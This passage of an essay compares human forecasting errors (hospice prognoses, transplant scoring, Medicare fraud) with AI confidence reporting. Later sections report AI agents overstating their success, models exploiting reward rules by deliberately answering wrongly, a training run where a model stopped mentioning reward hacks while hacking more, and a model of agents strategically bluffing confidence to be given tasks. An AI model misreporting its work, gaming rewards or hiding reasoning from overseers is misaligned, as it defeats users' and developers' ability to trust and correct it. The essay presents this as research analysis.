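On average, predicted survival was 5.3 times actual survival. A few extreme cases raise this average, because a patient who was expected to live 60 days but died after two contributes a ratio of 30. Dividing every estimate by five would therefore be a poor correction. In a commentary published with the study, Colin Murray Parkes, a psychiatrist who had studied the same problem in 1972, noted that dividing them all by two would have made them only marginally more accurate. The correlation between predicted and actual survival was just 0.28, so the doctors were also poor at telling which patients would die first, which rescaling their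 estimates cannot fix.

The selection effect can't easily explain the optimism. Patients usually reach hospice because a doctor thinks they have less than six months to live, and selecting for low estimates should make those estimates too short on average. The doctors who were too optimistic had also examined the patient more recently (13.8 days earlier on average) than those who gave accurate estimates (19.5 days), which makes it less likely that the optimism came from sudden declines the doctors hadn't seen.

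Doctors who had known the patient longer made more errors. Each extra year of acquaintance raised the odds of an overly pessimistic estimate, relative to an accurate one, by 12%, so the result doesn't support the idea that attachment makes doctors too hopeful. Christakis and Lamont suggest that doctors with less personal investment in the patient might do better. Experience helped more clearly, with the odds of an optimistic error 63% lower for the most experienced quarter of doctors.

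Doctors can estimate survival much better in other circumstances. *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues, 2005) asked cancer specialists about 102 people newly referred with incurable cancer. For each person, the specialists imagined a group of similar patients and estimated how long the longest-lived 10%, the middle patient and the shortest-lived 10% would survive. Their estimates were well calibrated, whereas Norwegian oil companies' ranges of the same kind were badly calibrated. Asking about a group may have helped the specialists, but their patients were also much further from death, with a median survival of 12 months, so comparing the two studies of doctors doesn't isolate the effect of the question.

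### What doctors would tell the patient

In the same telephone survey, each doctor gave a best estimate of the patient's survival. About two minutes and 20 questions later, the interviewer asked what the doctor would tell the patient or family if they insisted on a figure. *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life* (Lamont and Christakis, 2001) reports the answers for the cancer patients.

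| Survival | Median |
|---|---|
| Doctor's private estimate | 75 days |
| What the doctor would tell the patient | 90 days |
| Actual | 26 days |

Doctors had private survival estimates for 300 patients but would have shared them with only 37%. They would have given 28% a longer estimate and 12% a shorter one, and refused to give the other 23% any figure. The longer estimates typically added a month.

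Most of the error was already in the doctors' private estimates. At the median, these exceeded actual survival by 49 days, and the estimates doctors would have given patients exceeded the private ones by another 15. The two gaps don't add up exactly because the 90-day figure leaves out patients who would have been told nothing. If every doctor had been frank, the 15-day gap would have disappeared, but patients would still have expected to live about three times as long as they did.

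The doctors may have forgotten their first answer, but forgetting alone should produce about as many increases as decreases, and there were 85 increases and 36 decreases. Lamont and Christakis also point out that the interval was short and that interviewers repeated the first answer to any doctor who asked. Still, the data look somewhat like what forgetting would produce, which is a second answer that tends to be higher when the first was unusually low and lower when it was unusually high. Patients who would have heard an inflated figure had the shortest private estimates, averaging 81 days, and those who would have heard a deflated one had the longest, averaging 128.

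The conversations were hypothetical, and doctors might be more or less frank at a bedside. Nobody asked them why the numbers differed. Kindness is an obvious possible reason. Doubt is another, since doctors with less than 50% confidence in their estimate had over four times the odds of preferring to say nothing rather than be frank. The doctors stood to earn nothing from the patient's answer, so their stake differed in kind from a bank's or an engineer's.

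### The six-month rule

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, uses the same forecast to decide whether to pay for hospice care. *Hospice services* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes the rules. When a patient enters hospice, the patient's own doctor and a hospice doctor must both certify that the patient is likely to live no more than six months if the disease takes its usual course. This certificate covers up to 90 days. The hospice doctor alone can then renew it for another 90 days, and after that for 60 days at a time, without limit.

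Federal regulations (eCFR) base the certificate on the doctor's "clinical judgment". *Hospice Terminal Prognosis*, guidance from the Medicare contractor CGS, adds that the medical record must support that judgment and that a diagnosis alone may not be enough.

This six-month eligibility rule pushes doctors' stated forecasts down, whereas talking to the patient pushes them up. In the Chicago study, all 468 patients were already in hospice, but doctors privately estimated that 55 of them would live more than 180 days. Some of these 55 may not have been on Medicare, and a few doctors may have meant exactly six months. Most of the admissions were still reasonable, because the doctors had overestimated how long these patients would live. Their predicted survival averaged almost 19 times their actual survival.

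The rule also gives dying people a reason to want a forecast that many never get. *Understanding the Utility of Less Than Six-Month Prognosis Using Administrative Data* (2024) found that only 10.8% of the nursing-home residents with cancer it studied had a recorded prognosis of under six months. These prognoses were rarely wrong, and residents who had one had higher odds of entering hospice, but many other dying residents had no such prognosis on record.

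### Which patients hospices enrol

Medicare pays a hospice for every day a patient is enrolled, whether or not anyone visits. In 2024 it paid an average of about $191 a day. Patients need the most care in their first and last days, so the days in between are more profitable. A hospice therefore earns the most from patients whom doctors certify as dying soon but who live for years.

For-profit hospices have longer stays and higher margins, by MedPAC's figures.

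| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Average stay, 2024 | 120 days | 71 days |
| Average stay, neurological conditions, 2024 | 194 days | 129 days |
| Medicare profit margin, 2023 | 13.7% | −1.3% |

For-profit hospices admit more people with slowly progressing diseases, which explains part of the gap, but the gap persists within every type of diagnosis. Medicare spent $28.3 billion on hospice in 2024, including $17.5 billion on patients whose stays exceeded 180 days.

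Gruber, Howard and colleagues (2025) found in *Dying or Lying?* that the share of hospice patients who died within six months fell from 86.4% in 2000 to 79.2% in 2018. In for-profit hospices it was 73.4%. These figures fit the suspicion that for-profit hospices certify people who aren't dying, but they don't prove it. If "a life expectancy of six months" means an even chance of dying within that time, an honest doctor could certify a group of patients in which almost half live longer than six months.

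Hospices can also profit without misstating anything, by seeking patients whose survival is hard to predict. *Hospice Use Among Medicare Beneficiaries With Parkinson Disease* covers 1.24 million hospice patients with Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson disease or a related dementia. Their median stay was 33 days, but the mean was 114, because about a fifth stayed for more than 180 days. A hospice that recruits such patients can give each one an honest prognosis and still collect many long stays. In this case the forecaster selects the patients, instead of the gate, and checking certificates one at a time won't reveal it.

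The evidence that hospices admit ineligible patients is stronger for those that exceed Medicare's payment cap. The cap limits Medicare's total payments to each hospice to a fixed sum per patient, worth about 178 days of ordinary home care in 2026. In 2023, 28% of hospices exceeded the cap, including more than half of those in California. Hospices over the cap discharged unusually many patients alive, even compared with hospices treating similar diagnoses, and MedPAC takes this as a sign that they admit people who don't qualify.

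### Caps, lawsuits and a wrong threshold

The cap limits what a hospice gains from long stays without anyone having to judge a forecast. It also gives a hospice near its limit a reason to discharge living patients. Gruber and colleagues compared patients of the same hospice in the same year, when it was more or less likely to exceed the cap. Pressure from the cap raised the monthly rate of live discharge by one percentage point, from a base of 4.4%, and raised the share of patients who died within the next 12 months by about two points, from a base of 75%. Of the patients discharged alive under heavy pressure, 70% later returned to hospice, half of them within 28 days.

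The government has also sued hospices for false certification. Gruber and colleagues identified 163 lawsuits, 37% of which ended in settlements, worth $351 million in total. Sued hospices cut the share of patients staying more than 180 days by 1.3 percentage points, from 13.5%. Lawyers for hospices argue that a prediction can't be false, and in one prominent case, against a company called AseraCare, the court agreed. That is a fair point about a single patient, just as one dry day doesn't refute a 70% chance of rain. But a hospice's predictions for 1,000 patients can be checked together against Medicare's records of when those patients died.

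The case for stricter enforcement depends on six months being the right cutoff. To test this, Gruber and colleagues compared dementia patients in the same neighbourhood who were diagnosed before or after for-profit hospices opened nearby. For a patient who enrolled because a hospice had become available, Medicare saved about $29,000 over five years, mostly on nursing facilities and home care. Enrolment also raised mortality by nine percentage points. That increase is hard to interpret because hospice patients agree to give up life-prolonging treatment, but it means that certifying a patient as likely to die soon can help bring about the death. Lenient certification may save public money and still be wrong for patients who didn't understand the choice.

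Medicare has recently adopted blunter measures. By June 2025 it had reviewed claims from 668 hospices in four states with suspiciously rapid growth, and expelled 122 of them. In November 2026 it extended a nationwide freeze on new hospices by six months, according to Bureaucracy Times' *CMS Extends Medicare Freeze as Fraud Risks Persist* (2026). Udesky (2026) reports in *Hospice’s Bad Reputation Amid Fraud Crisis Will Hurt Patients, Industry Experts Warn* that some researchers and hospices fear overly punitive rules will put patients at risk.

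### A formula for liver patients

In 2000, Parkes advised doctors to stop guessing and use tested indices. The US liver transplant system did something similar two years later. Donated livers are scarce, so the system ranks patients by how urgently they need one.

Before 2002, the ranking depended partly on doctors' grading of symptoms such as confusion and fluid in the abdomen, on time spent waiting, and on whether the patient was in intensive care. A transplant centre could move a patient up the list by moving them into an intensive care bed. In February 2002 the system switched to the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which predicts death within three months from three blood tests:

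MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Bilirubin is a waste product that a healthy liver removes, INR measures how slowly blood clots, and creatinine reflects kidney function. Lab values below 1 count as 1, and the maximum score is 40. A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1 scores 15.

MELD predicted death within three months better than the symptom-based score it replaced. When Russell Wiesner and colleagues tested both on 3,437 people on the waiting list, MELD had an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.76 for the older score. In the first year of the new system, about 12% fewer people joined the list, mainly because registering early no longer gave patients priority. Deaths on the list fell slightly, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the formula.

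The economist Jason Snyder found that intensive care use among liver patients dropped once the rule change stopped it from affecting transplant priority, and dropped most in areas where several transplant centres competed. Changes in patients' health didn't explain the drop, so centres had evidently admitted some earlier patients to intensive care to raise their priority.

### Exceptions and false inputs

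A patient with a small liver tumour may have nearly normal blood tests but will lose the chance of a cure if the tumour grows, so such patients get extra points. In 2002 the people who wrote the rule set these too high. They gave a typical eligible tumour 29 points, then cut this to 24 in 2003 and 22 in 2005. The share of livers going to cancer patients rose from under a tenth to roughly a quarter. Because the error was in the rule, they could measure it and correct it for everyone at once.

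For less standard cases, doctors could ask a regional board of colleagues for an exception. The formula had removed doctors' judgement and persuasion from the process, and these requests brought them back. In 2019 a national board replaced the 11 regional ones, and most approved exceptions now give the patient a fixed score based on the scores other recipients in the area had at transplant.

People can also falsify the inputs. A patient who has had dialysis twice in the past week counts as having a creatinine of 4, which raises the example patient's MELD score from 15 to 28. In 2012, investigators in Germany, which also uses MELD, found that staff at several hospitals had reported false data, including dialysis that never took place. Hospital records can expose this kind of lie, but a doctor's impression of a patient's confusion is much harder to check.

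### Heart patients and the choice of treatment

The US ranks patients waiting for a heart largely by the treatment they are receiving, not by a score like MELD, on the reasoning that only very sick people need the most drastic treatments. Since October 2018 the system has had six levels. Patients with a balloon pump, a device threaded into the main artery to help the heart, can qualify for the second most urgent level, while those on high-dose heart drugs usually qualify only for the third.

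After the change, the share of recipients who had a balloon pump at transplant roughly tripled. Part of that increase would have happened even if doctors had treated patients as before, because the new rules moved patients with pumps up the queue. But doctors also began to list more patients with balloon pumps and fewer on high-dose drugs, which the new queue order can't explain. Some of these patients may have needed the pump, and the figures don't separate them from patients who received it to raise their priority.

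Auditors would find nothing false in such a case, because the patient does have a pump. But the pump can cause bleeding and damage the leg, so gaming a treatment-based rule can do more harm than exaggerating on a form. The 2018 rules require evidence of dangerously low blood flow as well as the pump, and the transplant network has since asked centres to show that drugs had failed or were unsuitable.

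Replacing judgement with a formula works best when the inputs describe the patient's condition and someone else can measure them again, which is true of bilirubin but not of a choice of treatment. Even with good inputs, doctors still decide whom to put on the list and when to request an exception, so those decisions need their own records. A formula would be harder to use for hospice, because Gruber and colleagues found long stays very difficult to predict at admission, apart from the link with dementia.

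## AI confidence reports when nothing depends on them

Hospice doctors' forecasts were badly wrong even when nothing depended on them, and the same seems to be true of AI models. Developers train a language model in several stages with different rewards, some of which don't depend on whether the model's confidence is accurate. A model can therefore end up badly overconfident even if its confidence reports have never triggered a decision.

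### Pretraining and human preferences

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Suppose 70% of the texts that begin a certain way continue with "yes" and 30% with "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of *q* has an average penalty of

−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

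If a token comes next 70% of the time, the expected logarithmic penalty is smallest when the model gives that token a probability of *q* = 0.7. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic penalty is strictly proper, so pretraining rewards calibrated token probabilities. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) adds the condition that the training text must be representative of the task. If 70% of texts repeat a popular mistake, the model learns to give the mistake a probability of 70%.

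Early results fitted this account. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions if they were large enough and suitably prompted.

Developers then usually train the model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred ones more likely. Xie and colleagues credit a 2023 study by Katherine Tian and others with showing that this training makes models systematically overconfident. According to *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), the same study found that stated confidence was a better guide than token probabilities on factual questions.

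The mechanism is easiest to see in direct preference optimization, a common form of this training. Its penalty depends only on how much more likely the preferred answer has become relative to the rejected one, and keeps shrinking as that ratio grows. This pushes the model towards certainty, even if the preferred answer is right only 70% of the time.

### Rewards for correct answers

Many models then go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as math problems. A program checks each answer and gives the model a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

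Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. A model that always gives the first answer gets an average reward of 0.6, while a model that gives each answer in proportion to its chance gets 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Training therefore pushes the first answer's token probability towards 1. That probability then measures how often the model gives the answer rather than how likely it is to be right. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the best strategy can put all its probability on a single correct response unless the reward also encourages variety.

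A reward that depends only on correctness doesn't directly affect the confidence a model states. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average whether the model writes 5% or 99% beside it. Training can still change the stated number, but only as a side effect. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies a correctness-only reward as one that neither rewards nor penalises false confidence.

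Ma and colleagues measured these effects by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. Its average confidence, apparently measured from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. On five sets of test problems, the share of right answers rose from 46.4% to 57.4%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, average stated confidence rose less, from about 90% to 95%, and the error fell only because accuracy rose faster. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.53, so it became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

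Ma and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes overconfidence worse, but their main evidence is hard to interpret. They use a version of ECE that counts only overconfident groups of answers. For token probabilities, this measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 after training, while ordinary ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Under the paper's formula, the first measure can never exceed ordinary ECE, so the researchers must have calculated the two differently, perhaps by averaging one of them over overconfident answers alone.

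### Whether answer tokens carry any confidence information

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, disagree that reinforcement learning raises confidence. In their experiments, three small Qwen3 models were already so confident that their confidence could hardly rise. The models reasoned about multiple-choice questions or decided whether a prompt was safe, then gave a one-token answer. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each question, and the answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of the responses.

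Reinforcement learning makes some of a model's existing responses more common. If nearly all of them end with a probability close to 1, there are few cautious responses to reinforce. On one set of common-sense questions, training the largest model this way raised its accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8% and lowered its expected calibration error from 0.168 to 0.148, mainly because more of its confident answers were right.

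Yaldiz and colleagues tested why the probabilities were so extreme by replacing the model's reasoning on one question with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and still gave it a probability close to 1. They conclude that the answer token only copies the conclusion of the reasoning and carries no information about whether that conclusion is right.

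Xie and colleagues found that token probabilities were fairly informative but poorly calibrated, with an average AUROC between 0.75 and 0.81 across five open models and seven tasks. Part of the difference probably comes from which token they read. On open-ended tasks, they asked the model whether its finished answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so the model had to judge the answer instead of copying it. Probabilities can also cluster near 1 and still be informative, because AUROC depends only on their order. For example, AUROC is perfect if every right answer gets 0.999 and every wrong one gets 0.991.

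The swapping experiment is good evidence that an answer token after a chain of reasoning mostly reflects that reasoning. The experiment doesn't test stated confidence, but the model generates its confidence number with the same reasoning in its context, so a confident-sounding mistake may raise that number too.

In both studies, supervised training, in which the model imitates correct answers, improved calibration. This training uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining. In the experiment by Yaldiz and colleagues, it cut the largest model's ECE on the common-sense questions to 0.060 but raised accuracy less than reinforcement learning did. Xie and colleagues applied it to a Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034. They had to use the model's own correct solutions as examples to preserve its skills, because training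 on solutions from the original data set lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 92.5% to 83.1%.

### Rewards that include a scoring rule

Developers can also reward accurate confidence directly. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed asking the model for an answer and a confidence *q*, then paying

*R* = *C* − (*q* − *C*)²

where *C* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model does best by stating *q* = *p*, and since *p*² rises with *p*, it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

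Tan and colleagues show that if the weight on the Brier score is more than 1, the model can gain by answering wrongly on purpose. With a weight of 2, an honest attempt at a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right has an expected reward of −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns zero. Tan and colleagues found that models exploit such rewards on some questions in practical data sets.

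Ma and colleagues compared several kinds of training on the same model. The model stated its confidence each time, and the table gives averages over their five sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward | Right answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Correctness and Brier score together | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards for answer and confidence | 60.8% | 0.128 |

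Adding the Brier score removed more than half of the calibration error. Ma and colleagues emphasise the loss of accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%. The AIME has only 30 problems, so this drop amounts to about two of them. Accuracy rose on three of the five test sets, and the average drop was less than one percentage point. The average drop is about four points when the comparison is with a correctness-trained model that doesn't have to state its confidence, but most of that drop also appears when the correctness-trained model has to state a number.

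Ma and colleagues explain the trade-off as a conflict between gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the model. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often. Method A is right 60% of the time, and the model states 95% confidence in it. Method B is right 20% of the time, and the model states 75%. Rewarding correctness favours A, which raises average confidence. But the model is overconfident, and lowering its average confidence favours B.

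However, the proof treats the accuracy that confidence has to match as fixed. A model that used only B would lower its average confidence from 85% to 75%, but its accuracy would fall from 40% to 20%, so it would be more overconfident. The combined reward accounts for this drop in accuracy because it scores each answer against its own outcome. The average reward is 0.24 for A and −0.26 for B, so there is no conflict in this example. The conflict may still occur in practice, but the proof doesn't show that every combined reward has it.

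The last row of the table shows the researchers' solution, which rewards answer tokens only for correctness and confidence-report tokens only for calibration. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the confidence target for each attempt is a mixture of whether that attempt was right and the share of all eight that were right. When the researchers removed this separation, ECE doubled to 0.258 and accuracy fell to 57.3%.

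This method also has a theoretical flaw because its penalty, the unsquared distance from the target, is not a proper score. If five of the eight attempts are right and the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 81% for a right answer and 31% for a wrong one. A model that can't tell which of its attempts are right does best by always stating 81%, though its real chance of being right is 63%.

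The method's results also seem to depend on the model's starting point. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the method left an ECE of 0.29 on one mathematics test, but 0.09 when the model first had supervised training in stating its confidence. Models tend to start out mostly using a few confidence values, and the supervised training weakened this tendency. But on unfamiliar kinds of question, supervised training alone made confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

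All these methods need checkable answers, and most of the results come from small models. The methods also assume that the model has nothing else to gain from the number it states.

### Web search and running code

AI agents rarely answer from memory alone. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how tools affect the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model. The model answered factual questions with or without web search, and mathematics problems with or without the ability to run code. The table gives its average confidence on questions it got wrong under all three conditions.

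| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA, search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024, code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025, code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500, code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that search returns plenty of text that seems to support an answer, whether or not it is relevant, while a program gives definite feedback when something fails.

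That explanation is plausible, but the experiment used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so some of the difference may come from the subject rather than the tool. The figures also leave out right answers, so the table would look the same if running code lowered confidence in right and wrong answers equally. Even the most cautious version of the model was 87% confident on problems it had got wrong.

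Running code reveals only the mistakes that produce an error. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent working in a company's business software, which rejected badly formed commands but accepted poor decisions and breaches of policy. The agent almost always reported success. The paper suggests that training on code may teach agents to treat a task as complete once the program runs.

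Xuan and colleagues tried a smaller weight on the Brier score for search agents, and a new reward that is always higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. Training reduced ECE by up to 68%, and agents trained on a stored copy of Wikipedia stayed better calibrated when they searched the live web. If the new reward is set to weight right and wrong answers differently, it encourages false reports, as the rain forecaster's asymmetric penalty did.

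### Agents' estimates of their own success

A coding agent has to predict the result of dozens of steps, which is harder than judging a single answer. Kaddour and colleagues gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems whose solutions change 107 lines in four files on average. A second agent, built on the same model, then estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run or change it.

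The researchers asked for this estimate before the work began, at three points during it, and after it was finished. They also tried a second kind of final review, in which the agent had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
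| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After finishing, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After finishing, search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Every average was too high except Claude's estimate three quarters of the way through, which was too low. Estimates fell by about as much for attempts that later succeeded as for those that failed, so the drop didn't come from the agent noticing which attempts were failing. The prompt used during the work may have contributed, since it included an instruction to consider signs of confusion.

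Seeing the finished work didn't help much either. In all three models, the estimates made before starting separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary final review. For Claude, the AUROC was 0.64 before starting and 0.55 in the final review. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but it is surprising that reading the solution brought no visible improvement. Kaddour and colleagues think that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the right setting in the Chromium browser engine. After seeing a tidy solution, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

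Asking several models for an opinion wouldn't have solved the problem. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

The models' overconfidence can't come mainly from favouring their own work, as a project's promoters do, because each model was also overconfident about the other's work. On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT's average confidence was 74% in its own solutions and 51% in Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72% in its own and 91% in GPT's.

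### Looking for bugs and correcting the numbers

Searching for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 percentage points and more than doubled the cost per task, from 23 cents to 52. In one example, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change in a library catalogue an 85% chance of success. The bug-seeking reviewer gave it 25% because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and the change did fail.

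Such examples suggest that the reviewer finds real problems, but an instruction to be critical could also lower every estimate by the same amount. GPT's estimates did fall by roughly the same amount on successful attempts (11 points) and failed ones (12 points). Claude's fell by 8 points on successful attempts and 16 on failed ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. The larger drops on failed attempts look more like real detection, but the difference is not statistically significant for either model.

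Platt scaling, a simple statistical correction, worked better for GPT than the search for bugs. It fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into observed success rates, much as reference class forecasting uses past overruns to correct a builder's budget. Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, while the search for bugs cut it only to 0.30.

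This is less impressive than it sounds, because Kaddour and colleagues don't describe testing the correction on new tasks, and anyone could get a similar ECE by writing 35%, GPT's overall success rate, on every task. The reviews had an AUROC of only 0.58, so they contained little information beyond that rate. After an accurate correction, most estimates would be fairly close to 35%, and a gate requiring 80% would probably approve almost nothing, which is the right result for agents this poor at judging their work.

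The Brier scores, where lower is better, also show that each model's overall success rate would have been a more useful forecast than the agents' own estimates for individual tasks. Always forecasting that rate would score 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. When the agents searched for bugs, their estimates scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, and their other estimates were worse.

### Evidence from other agents

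Later studies also find overconfidence, though its size varies widely. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before acting. Every model overestimated its success. On the easier of two task sets, the gap between predicted and actual success was 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B, the worst. On the harder set, the models lowered their predictions, but not by enough, and the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

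GLM-5.2's gap is much smaller than the 35 to 77 points that Kaddour and colleagues found in confidence reports made before work began. The difference may reflect better models or easier tasks.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of asking agents for their confidence, and all three gave numbers well above the success rate. The paper found the numbers useful for ranking cases, but not as probabilities unless they were recalibrated. It suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to, but this can't fully explain the overconfidence, because the coding agents were just as overconfident before they started work.

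Research agents show similar behaviour. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists overconfidence in weak hypotheses among the recurring failures of a GPT-5 agent that tried to improve on published machine learning methods. The agent beat the methods it started from in one of 15 attempts.

### Agreement and debate

The nearest AI counterpart to client pressure is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with what their users seem to believe. No client can dismiss a model, but if the people who compare answers during preference training like to hear that they are right, training will reward agreement much as repeat business rewards a helpful expert. Prasad and Nguyen cite earlier research in which models gave up correct beliefs during a persuasive conversation.

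A user who says "I'm sure this fix works" may therefore get a higher confidence report than one who says nothing. An owner can reduce this risk by asking for the estimate in a separate conversation that leaves out the user's opinion, just as a court could prevent one side from briefing an expert.

Prasad and Nguyen tested a different kind of pressure, arguing for an assigned side. Ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, held three-round debates on six policy questions. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning. The two sides' chances have to add up to 100%, so the average should be 50%.

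| Opponent | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 73% | 78% | 83% |
| A copy of itself | 64% | 69% | 75% |
| A copy, after being told its chance is 50% | 50% | 56% | 57% |
| A copy, with both sides' numbers made public | 64% | 69% | 74% |

In 62% of the debates between different models, both sides ended up at least 75% sure of winning. Human college debaters are overconfident too. In an earlier study, they gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average.

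The design may explain part of the increase. Each model reported its confidence after giving its own latest speech but before reading its opponent's, so its best arguments had always not yet been answered. A well-calibrated debater would allow for that, since the opponent was about to speak too.

The models' confidence hardly changed when their opponents could see it, which suggests that bluffing wasn't the main cause. Like the forensic experts, they seem to have been influenced by the case they had to argue. But the debates had no neutral observers to give estimates for comparison, and newer models may behave differently.

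### Penalising what a model admits

An accident at Google shows how training can change what a model reports about its work without improving the work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any product, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly.

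According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to these signs, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

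The German loan officers may have had much the same effect on their banks' default estimates by no longer recording weak management. In both cases, reporting bad news led to a worse result for whoever did it, and the reports became rarer while the problems remained. A developer who simply penalised low confidence would probably get fewer low numbers and just as many failures. A Brier reward is safer because it compares the stated confidence with what happened.

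## AI agents whose stated confidence decides whether they are used

Two papers from October 2026 gave language models an incentive to report high confidence. In one, a user pays the agent to do a task only if its stated chance of success is high enough. In the other, six agents compete for two places, which go to the two that report the highest confidence.

### A game between a user and an agent

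*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who has a series of tasks and can either do each one personally or pay an AI agent to try. A finished task is worth 1. The user always succeeds but spends effort worth 0.50 per task. The agent charges 0.10 per task, whether or not it succeeds.

Each task is either easy for the agent, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. The agent knows which it is and reports either 85% or 15%. The user expects to keep 0.75 by delegating an easy task, 0.05 by delegating a hard one, and 0.50 by doing the work without the agent. Delegating is better for the user only if the chance of success is above 60%, so a user who believes the report will delegate when it is 85% and not when it is 15%.

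The agent is paid for every task it is given, whether or not it succeeds, so its only reason to be honest is its reputation. Some agents always report the truth, and others, which the paper calls strategic, report whatever earns them the most. Agents also differ in ability: 80% of tasks are easy for an able agent and 20% for a less able one. The user doesn't know how honest or able an agent is and has to learn this from results, but sees a result only after delegating a task. An agent that reports 15% confidence isn't given the task, so it has no failure on its record, just as a project the board rejects can't overrun.

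### Why honest reporting doesn't last

The game has two rounds. In the second, a strategic agent has no later round to consider, so it reports 85% on every task if the user acts on the report.

A failure in the first round could lose the agent its fee in the second, but not if the user expects every agent to be honest. Such a user takes a report of 85% as proof that the task was easy and attributes any failure to the 15% chance of bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task can then claim 85%, collect the fee, and fail without losing trust. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour).

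Once the user expects some bluffing, failures do count against the agent. Suppose one failure would end the user's trust, and the agent gives a weight of δ (delta) to this round's fee and 1 − δ to the next. A bluff on a hard task earns the fee now but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. It pays if

δ > 0.85(1 − δ)

which means δ above about 0.46. More patient agents bluff on only some of their hard tasks. They can't stop completely, because failures would then look like bad luck again and bluffing would cost nothing.

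If the user is already nearly certain that the agent is honest, one failure barely changes that belief, so a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is. In the model, an agent can also understate its chances of success, but only if the user thinks that most agents are strategic.

### Bluffing by a model that knew its chances

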